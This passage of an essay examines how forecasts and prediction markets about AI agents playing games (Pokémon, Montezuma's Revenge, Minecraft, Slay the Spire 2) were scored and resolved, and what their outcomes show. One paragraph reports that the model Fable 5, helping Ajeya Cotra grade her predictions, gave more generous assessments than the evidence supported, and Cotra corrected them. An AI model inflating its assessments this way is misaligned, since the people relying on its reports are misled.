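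Prieto checked for bias by calculating, for each question, what percentage of its probability the forecast had put below the actual result. If a crowd is unbiased, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions. If they cluster near 100%, the results tended to be higher than the crowd forecast.

He found no sign of overall bias across the 69 questions because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, such as tests of text and image processing, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts for economic measures were perhaps slightly too high.

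The forecasts were only modestly accurate. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus' resolved questions with numerical or date answers. Spreading probability evenly over the permitted range gives a score of zero, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above that. Prieto reports that Metaculus' own 2023 analysis of 152 resolved AI questions also found that its forecasts beat chance but did worse than its average over all topics.

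Two of Prieto's other findings bear on the Pokémon forecasts. Accuracy was not noticeably worse for questions with longer horizons, and it did not improve with the number of forecasters. The tournament questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters each, which may be past the point where more people help. Prieto also cites Manifold's claim that calibration stops improving much beyond about 15 traders. The April market on Pokémon had 16, so its size alone may not explain its error, although those traders had 20 answers to price. Only five people forecast Claude's finish on Metaculus, well below both Manifold's 15 and the tournament's minimum of 25.

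Forecasters do not underestimate progress on every benchmark. In early 2021, Metaculus posted two questions about the highest score in Montezuma's Revenge by a machine-learning system without built-in knowledge of the game. *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a one-year horizon, and *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) had a two-year horizon.

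| Forecast for | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Result | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 80,950 | 46,770 to 379,500 | 43,791 | 42 |
| February 2023 | 1,084,000 | 137,400 to over 1,500,000 | 43,791 | 35 |

The two-year median forecast was about 25 times too high. The result was the same both times and was at the bottom of the range forecasters could choose from, which suggests that nobody beat the existing record in two years. Extending a trend doesn't account for the possibility that a record will stand because the problem is hard or because researchers have moved on to something else.

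Oddly, Metaculus gave the crowd good scores on both questions. Its baseline score is positive when a forecast beats one that spreads probability evenly over the range, and the crowd got 168 on the first question and 156 on the second. The crowd must have put a lot of probability close to the existing record while also giving large improvements a good chance. The median of 1,084,000 fell between these two possibilities, so on its own it doesn't show that the crowd took the possibility of no progress seriously.

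A more recent survey, described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), collected forecasts about 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The survey had no questions about games, so it is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that the bias Prieto found on benchmarks is not constant and that forecasters cannot simply correct for it.

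### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Individuals also publish predictions. They have no crowd to cancel out their errors, but they can explain what they mean and why. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, published two lists of five tasks, each including a game. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do each task on the first list by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each task on the second.

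The 80% prediction was that an AI would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The model could have no special training for the game, and its harness could give no more help than Claude's. The 20% prediction was that an AI would win Slay the Spire 2, the then-unreleased sequel to the card game, about as often as a top player. Cotra wanted to know whether an agent could learn a game while playing it, so she chose one that models could not have read guides to. If a model had seen guides to it, she would use a newer game of similar complexity.

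She scored all ten predictions in August in *Hurtling through 2026*:

| Area | Task with 80% chance | Status in August | Task with 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a wedding | Not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Close | Festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
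| Designing games | Simple visual novel | Probably done | Excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Publishable research paper | Ambiguous |

Cotra's ruling on Pokémon relies on Opus 4.7's completion of Red and Fable 5's of FireRed. She puts Fable 5's time at about 50 hours, not far from what she would expect of a ten-year-old. (She also gives Opus 4.7 about 112,000 steps for the whole game. Viewers reported exactly that number for Opus 4.5 in Cinnabar Mansion alone, so it may be a mix-up.)

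Cotra thinks comparing computation is fairer than comparing time. She assumes that a child's brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that a frontier model uses about 4 × 10^11 per token. On those figures, a child's brain performs 1.8 × 10^20 operations in 50 hours of play, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens. If Fable 5 used fewer tokens, it was more efficient than the child by this measure. Cotra thinks it was significantly more efficient, but the estimate for the brain is very rough. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the model, on data that included guides to the game.

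In Slay the Spire 2, the agents fell well short of the target. Cotra thinks more practice would have improved their results, but probably not to the level of a top player. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has had agents play the first Slay the Spire, and she understands their score was also far below top human level. Her August post compares the agents with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, while the January version did not specify a number of hours. The change makes the target easier to hit, but the agents still missed it, so the ruling is unaffected.

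If the 80% forecast is right, it gets a Brier score of 0.08, and so does the 20% forecast if no agent reaches the target by 31 December 2026. Neither result would be strong evidence about Cotra's judgement. If her five 80% forecasts were independent and perfectly calibrated, all five would come true 33% of the time, so even that result would be weak evidence that she had been too cautious. Scoring in August also makes AI look more ahead of schedule, because targets that AI hasn't reached can't be counted as missed until the end of the year.

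Two of the models involved, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, helped Cotra with the scoring. Fable's assessments were more generous. Its assessment was that an AI had probably already organised a children's party, but Cotra noted that Sol's was more sceptical, and she leaned towards Sol's. Fable's assessment was also, at first, that an AI had produced a suitable four-minute film, but Cotra asked for examples and found them too simple.

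She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with game playing "a bit ahead". In the 2025 survey, she had instead been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark, although she had greatly underestimated revenue. Adjusting her 2026 predictions for her 2025 record would have made the game forecasts worse.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The odds someone accepts in a bet show how confident they are. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet made on 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, the policy researcher who made the Atari forecasts. If AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus' choice.

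One task is to learn the basics of "almost any new video game" within a few minutes to a few hours, and to solve original puzzles in its world. The others include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

At these odds, a bettor who cared only about money would need at least a 91% chance of winning to take Brundage's side (20,000 / 22,000). In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Brundage a 17% chance, which would make his expected loss about $16,300.

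The odds are weaker evidence than they appear, because both men promised to donate their stated amounts whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus' beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's strong confidence.

Requiring eight tasks out of ten may exaggerate the disagreement. If all the tasks were equally hard and independent, a 91% chance of completing at least eight would require a chance of about 89% for each, and a 17% chance would require about 60%. Someone at 60% and someone at 89% both think that AI will probably learn new games this quickly by 2028. But the film task is much easier than the Nobel-level discovery, so neither the 60% nor the 89% can be read as a forecast for the game task.

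The judges will decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, meaning roughly $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. Nobody has to have done the task already, so the judges may have to estimate what would have happened if someone had tried, as with AI Impacts' tasks. Brundage can win with two tasks unmet, so the outcome of the bet may not show whether AI can master a new game within hours.

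## How question resolution limits what a forecast teaches

The result of a forecast question is evidence about AI agents only if it depended on what the agents could do. In several questions about games, the result depended at least as much on the amount of help the judge allowed or on what the judge meant by "AI".

### How much help is too much

In a Manifold market on whether an LLM would become a "Pokémon Master" by the end of 2025, the creator tried to settle the rules on help in advance. The model had to finish one of the main Pokémon games with minimal help from ordinary software. Developers could make general improvements to the harness during a run, but could not help with a specific obstacle. As a yardstick, the creator called Claude's pathfinding tool "a little bit cheating" and said that something roughly twice as bad might not count.

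When Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, the market's creator excluded the run. Joel Zhang had added the helper for boulder puzzles while the agent was already in Victory Road, which the creator considered clearly unacceptable. On 4 June, during Gemini's second run, the creator announced that this one would count if it finished without further help. The harness still had the boulder helper, but it had been there from the start of the run. The market resolved Yes on 10 June.

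The creator had good reason to treat the two runs differently, because the second showed that the harness worked without a developer reacting to each new problem. But the choice moved the milestone's date by more than five weeks.

The "twice as bad" rule was harder to apply, because nobody could measure it. Claude's pathfinding tool covered only the current screen, whereas Gemini had a permanent map and a list of the tiles it could reach. One viewer called the difference "more like 100x as much help" and argued that no model could cross the Safari Zone without such a map. Julian Bradshaw, who had compared the two harnesses that spring, replied that the map filled in only as Gemini explored, so it resembled the notes files that the rules allowed. Both descriptions are accurate. The creator agreed with Bradshaw but called the run "on the edge". The viewer's stricter reading would probably have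 excluded o3's completion of Red too, because o3 had a mapping tool.

By the time the run ended, at least one trader had placed a bet relying on the creator's announcement, so the creator could hardly reconsider it. In a closing comment, the creator wrote that Pokémon had probably already lost its value for comparing models, because developers had begun to optimise for it.

### Whether a scripted bot is an AI

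The title of the Minecraft speedrun markets, "AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes", left unclear what counted as AI. A trader asked about a bot that had reportedly beaten the game in about three hours by following hand-written steps. The creator of the Manifold market with a 2028 deadline replied that such bots were allowed and that machine learning was not required.

Other traders objected that the title said "AI", not "any computer program". One compared a mostly scripted bot to a language model that runs somebody's ready-made program for ordering a chair, where few people would say that the AI had ordered the chair. Someone on the other side pointed out that people often called Deep Blue, the chess computer, an AI. The creator argued that the dispute would not matter in practice, because a ten-minute run takes so many fast decisions that nobody could write them all down in a lifetime,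 so whatever succeeded would have to be intelligent.

That argument may be right, but it is also a forecast. If it is wrong, the market could resolve Yes because of a script, and the result would show little about what learning agents can do.

The creator added the clarification on 29 September 2025, so part of the market's rise between that month and March 2026 may reflect the wider definition of AI rather than better agents.

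A trader in Manifold's *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2027?* noticed another conflict. The market generally follows the official speedrunning rules, which, on the trader's reading, limit a player to what is on the screen and to a mouse and keyboard. But the market also permits "scaffolds" (harnesses). If the official rules took precedence, the trader wrote, the chance could be "basically 0%"; the market price was 12%. The creator had already allowed modifications that report the blocks in view, which favours the lenient reading, but the description lets uninvolved people decide case by case which official rules apply.

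### Montezuma's Revenge: a question without a ruling

Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) attracted 90 forecasters, whose median prediction was June 2019, with quartiles of October 2018 and August 2020. The question closed to new forecasts on 16 August 2018, but more than six years later Metaculus still listed it as waiting to be resolved.

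There was no shortage of candidates in 2018:

| Date | Claim | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | An OpenAI agent scored 74,500, more than any published result | It learned from a human demonstration |
| By November 2018 | Another OpenAI agent found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, and occasionally all 24 | It did not reliably find every room |
| November 2018 | Uber's Go-Explore averaged over 400,000 points | Critics disputed how it explored and how Uber tested it |

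OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) explains that the agent in the first row started practising at carefully chosen points in a recording of one human game. The room counts for the other OpenAI agent come from GamesBeat.

Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* made the boldest claim, that the program reliably solved the entire game. The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018) repeated the claim to a wider public. Irpan (2018) was more careful. Go-Explore remembers places it has visited, goes back to them and explores from there. It scored 35,000, about three times the previous best, when it used only tiny greyscale copies of the screen to tell places apart. That is impressive, but far from the advertised two million. Irpan wrote that the controversy was over how the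 program represented places, how it returned to them and how Uber ran the final evaluation. The way it returned matters for a question about competency, because a program that can jump back to a saved position avoids much of what makes the game hard for a player.

Without a ruling on which candidate counts, we can't tell whether the 90 forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the July result counts, the milestone came before the lower quartile, and they were too pessimistic. If Go-Explore counts, the milestone came between the lower quartile and the median, so the forecast looks good. If none of the candidates counts, the forecasters may have been much too optimistic.

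### Four conditions and one Atari game

Montezuma's Revenge also appears in one of the best-known questions about AI, which Metaculus now words as a question about the first "weakly general" AI system. According to the original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, at the level of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize
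- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so that it could, for example, describe its progress while playing. If people disagree about a candidate, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

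A question like this resolves only once a system has met every condition, so the overall chance can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely condition. The same limit applies to the obstacles in a game.

The Atari game might well be the last condition to be met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick counted the other three as met. However, he credited each to a different model (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), whereas the question requires one system to meet all four. The 2018 agent that occasionally found all 24 rooms would also fail this requirement because it could not take an exam.

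People disagree about whether the game is the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest condition because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the system fail. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which refers to the Metaculus question, bet No because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

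In August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027, with 1,674 forecasters. This is partly a forecast of when somebody will make the effort to have a general-purpose model learn a 1980s video game, though people easily mistake it for a forecast of general intelligence. The median doesn't show how much of the forecast depends on that effort.

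### When a price mixes two readings

Metaculus warns that if careful readers understand the criteria differently, the forecasts themselves become less informative. An invented example shows how much information goes missing. Suppose traders think that an agent has a 10% chance of finishing a game under a strict reading of the rules and a 50% chance under a lenient one. They also think there is a 40% chance that the creator will choose the lenient reading. The fair price is

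0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

None of these traders thinks that the agent has a 26% chance of meeting either standard. Someone who sees only the price can't work backwards to the 10% or the 50%, because many other combinations give the same result:

| Chance under strict reading | Chance under lenient reading | Chance of lenient ruling | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 26% |
| 2% | 82% | 30% | 26% |
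| 20% | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| 26% | 26% | Any | 26% |

The 26% price implies only that the chance of success is at most 26% under the strict reading and at least 26% under the lenient one. The speedrun market is at 12%. If the strict reading makes success impossible there and traders think the two readings are equally likely, they must believe an agent has a 24% chance of succeeding under the lenient one.

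Changes in price are just as hard to interpret. In the example, the price rises to 34% if traders become more optimistic about the agent and raise their estimate from 50% to 70%. It also rises to 34% if they learn nothing about the agent but now think a lenient ruling is 60% likely.

Scores can also mislead. If the agent finishes and the creator rules leniently, a trader who forecast 26% gets a log score of −1.35. A trader who never noticed the strict reading and forecast 50% gets a better score, −0.69, despite understanding the question less fully.

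### What a yes, a date and a missed deadline teach

Even when nobody disputes how a question resolved, a single outcome provides limited evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 4% chance, as Manifold's traders did for an early finish in Pokémon, another gave it 40%, and it happened. Because the second forecaster gave the outcome ten times as much probability, someone who had trusted the two equally should now be 91% confident (10/11) that the second was right, assuming one of them was. Someone who had trusted the first forecaster four times as much should now be 71% confident in the second. If the event had not happened, the evidence would have favoured the first forecaster by only 1.6 to 1 (96% to 60%).

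The comparison is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because when a single question resolves Yes, whoever gave the highest probability always scores best. Someone who says 99% to every question would have beaten both forecasters. The result also doesn't show why the 4% was too low. That forecaster may have judged the agent correctly but misjudged how much help the rules would allow.

The date an agent finishes a game is more useful for judging a forecast than a Yes resolution alone. Suppose two people forecast when an agent will finish a game, on a question that closes after two years. Both assume a constant chance per month, but one expects a median wait of one year and the other four years.

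| Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes after one month | 3.8 to 1 for the one-year forecast |
| The agent finishes just before the two years are up | 1.4 to 1 for the one-year forecast |
| The agent finishes within two years, date unknown | 2.6 to 1 for the one-year forecast |
| The agent has not finished after two years | 2.8 to 1 for the four-year forecast |

The last row is a censored outcome. It is good evidence against the short forecast, even though nobody knows the true date. If the question stayed open, the evidence would get stronger, reaching 8 to 1 after four years without a finish. But a censored outcome can't distinguish between forecasts that both lie well beyond the deadline. For example, Metaculus has a question about when an AI will reach the main ending of the puzzle game The Talos Principle without being told that this is the goal. The combined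 forecast puts at least a quarter of the probability after December 2039, where the range ends. If no agent succeeds by then, someone who expected success in 2041 and put all their probability beyond the range will get the same score as someone who thought no agent would ever succeed.

It would be a mistake to throw such outcomes away. Suppose forecasters follow ten milestones for two years each, and agents reach three of them, after six, 12 and 18 months. The average of the three dates is one year, which makes progress look fast. If the chance per month is constant and the same for every milestone, the proper estimate of the yearly rate divides the number of successes by all the time spent waiting, including the 14 years spent on the seven milestones that nobody reached:

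3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 7 × 2) = 0.18 per year

That corresponds to a median wait of about four years.

### Many answers, little evidence

If the 40% forecaster had beaten the 4% forecaster by the same ratio on ten independent questions, the evidence would favor the first forecaster by ten billion to one, but by only ten to one if a single event had decided all ten. The 20 dates in Manifold's Pokémon market were close to the latter case, since Gemini's one run settled 18 of them.

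Most sets of questions fall somewhere in between. If the results of n questions have a correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Game milestones are likely to be strongly correlated, because one new model can reach several of them within weeks. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, write that developing and testing AI forecasters takes large numbers of diverse and difficult questions. Testing human forecasters takes them too, and games have supplied neither the numbers nor the diversity.

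Small crowds cause a separate problem, because their results may not apply to other forecasters. Only four people forecast on Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), which was about a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3. Their median forecast was July 2026 and their lower quartile June 2025, but the question resolved as 20 December 2024. The result shows that these four people underestimated AI on one occasion. Any conclusion about forecasters in general would require many more forecasters, or the same four on many more questions.

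### Which questions people write

People tend to write forecasting questions about games when a goal begins to look reachable. The description of the Pokémon Master market, for example, opens with the excitement about Anthropic's results with Claude 3.7. As a result, these questions over-represent goals at the edge of what agents can do, where small differences in the harness or the ruling can decide the outcome.

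Forecasting records leave out milestones that no question covered. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how the model finished Portal, the predecessor of Portal 2, in September 2026. A hobbyist known as CozyBlaze had connected the model to the game, which stayed paused while the model was processing. The long-running Metaculus question is about Portal 2, so this run could not resolve it, although the two games require much the same skills.

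Most questions resolve No. Metaculus puts the share at 70% on its main feed and at 80% among the yes/no questions in one of its tournaments for AI forecasters. A No can mean that agents tried and failed, or that nobody tried. One trader in the Minecraft speedrun market thought success depended on whether anyone would try, not on whether it was possible, and the market's creator largely agreed.

The distinction matters a great deal for what a No teaches. Suppose that an agent reaches a milestone if agents are able to and someone makes an attempt, and that the two are independent. A neglected game and a popular one can then have the same price for opposite reasons:

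| | Neglected game | Popular game |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone tries | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that agents are able to do it | 90% | 30% |
| Price | 27% | 27% |
| Chance that agents are able to do it, after a No | 86% | 4% |

A No resolution barely changes the estimate of agents' ability if the game is neglected, but it is nearly conclusive evidence that they can't yet complete the task if the game is popular. Someone who sees only the market price and the result can't tell which case applies. They would learn more from a report of a serious failed attempt than from the resolution.

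### Whether a game milestone should move wider forecasts

People follow these questions partly because they hope to learn about AI in general. Ajeya Cotra gives the best argument that they can. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she writes that games are a good way to measure how well an agent learns from experience within a single task. She wants to know whether an agent without a game-specific harness can experiment and improve over several hours. An agent that can do this in an unfamiliar game might also do it in an unfamiliar job, so an early success is a reason to expect faster progress elsewhere.

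By August, AI had reached some milestones earlier than Cotra predicted, but she wrote that she should not necessarily raise her other forecasts automatically. In January, she had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. Several people whose views she respects had also told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. If her 10% was too high to begin with, some early milestones might only justify leaving it unchanged.

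Reactions to GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 were similar. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day see this model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the ARC Prize organisers' reply that closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. This objection is weaker for Minecraft, which is far more open than a puzzle, but an agent there can die 605 times and carry on, and few jobs allow that many failures.

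How far to update on an early milestone depends on how much more likely it was if AI in general is progressing quickly than if it is not. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a major milestone outside games, and an agent then finishes a game earlier than expected. If the early finish was twice as likely if the major milestone is coming as if it is not, the estimate should rise from 10% to 18%. If a developer's new harness explains most of the success, the early finish may have been only 1.2 times as likely, and the estimate should rise to about 12%.

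The same reasoning applies to late milestones. Claude's long failure to finish Pokémon Red was weak evidence about programming, because its obstacle near the end was mainly noticing switches on a cave floor. Lowering forecasts for software because of that failure would have been a mistake, since METR's time horizon for Claude models grew about fivefold in 2025. The cause of a delay is usually more informative than its length. A game milestone justifies a large update only if the agent had little specialised help, the game was unfamiliar, and the obstacle required a skill that other work also needs. Few completions so far meet all three conditions.

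### Remedies and their costs

Question writers can prevent disputes about permitted help by specifying the harness in advance, as ARC Prize does with its standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with a second harness, which, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, lets it keep its earlier reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. A forecast tied to the standard harness is easier to compare across developers, but it may be a poor guide to what a model can do in the setup its developer would choose. A fixed harness also becomes outdated. Claude's handlers kept changing theirs as the models improved, so a question tied to the 2025 version would now be about a harness nobody uses.

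Another remedy is to ask about several thresholds. In the invented example, separate questions for the strict and lenient readings would have had prices of 10% and 50%, showing both beliefs. A Pokémon forecast could likewise have a separate question for the date of each badge. But more questions leave fewer forecasters for each one, as happened when 16 traders had to price 20 dates, and because the answers are closely correlated, they add less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

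Named judges can rule on cases no one foresaw. For questions that could be among the most important 1% on its site, Metaculus uses a Resolution Council, one or more people named in the criteria with the authority to rule. Marcus and Brundage have a panel for their bet. Cotra planned to rely on friends who understand current AI where a direct test would cost too much. Judges can also estimate whether an agent would have succeeded if someone had tried, which is probably the only way to get a useful ruling on a neglected game.

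This flexibility means that forecasters must predict how the judges will rule as well as what the agents will do. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* depended partly on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two AI researchers with a bet on the subject, would acknowledge the result. One trader worried that one of them would declare the prediction right in spirit but wrong under the bet's exact terms. The problem is worse when the judges are unnamed. In the "weak AGI" market, a trader refused to bet because the ruling depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

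In its question-writing guidelines, Metaculus says that a title should not give a mistaken impression of how the question might resolve. The term "AI" in the speedrun markets arguably gave such an impression. Wording is easy to clarify before people have made forecasts, but a later clarification that changes the meaning can hurt those who relied on the old one. Anyone comparing forecasters should also choose the scoring method before the results are known because, as Metaculus notes, it is usually possible afterward to find a method that supports the preferred conclusion.

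Recordings let other people check how a question was resolved. CozyBlaze published the code for the Portal run and about 24 hours of video, whereas Anthropic released only a time-lapse of Fable 5's FireRed run. But one person would need about ten working weeks to watch Gemini's second Pokémon run, which lasted 406.5 hours. Bosse and colleagues have built a system in which language models write and resolve forecasting questions, and similar tools could search such recordings for forbidden help. These tools could not find anything the developer left out of the recording, and even a complete video of a successful run doesn't show how many failed runs came before it.
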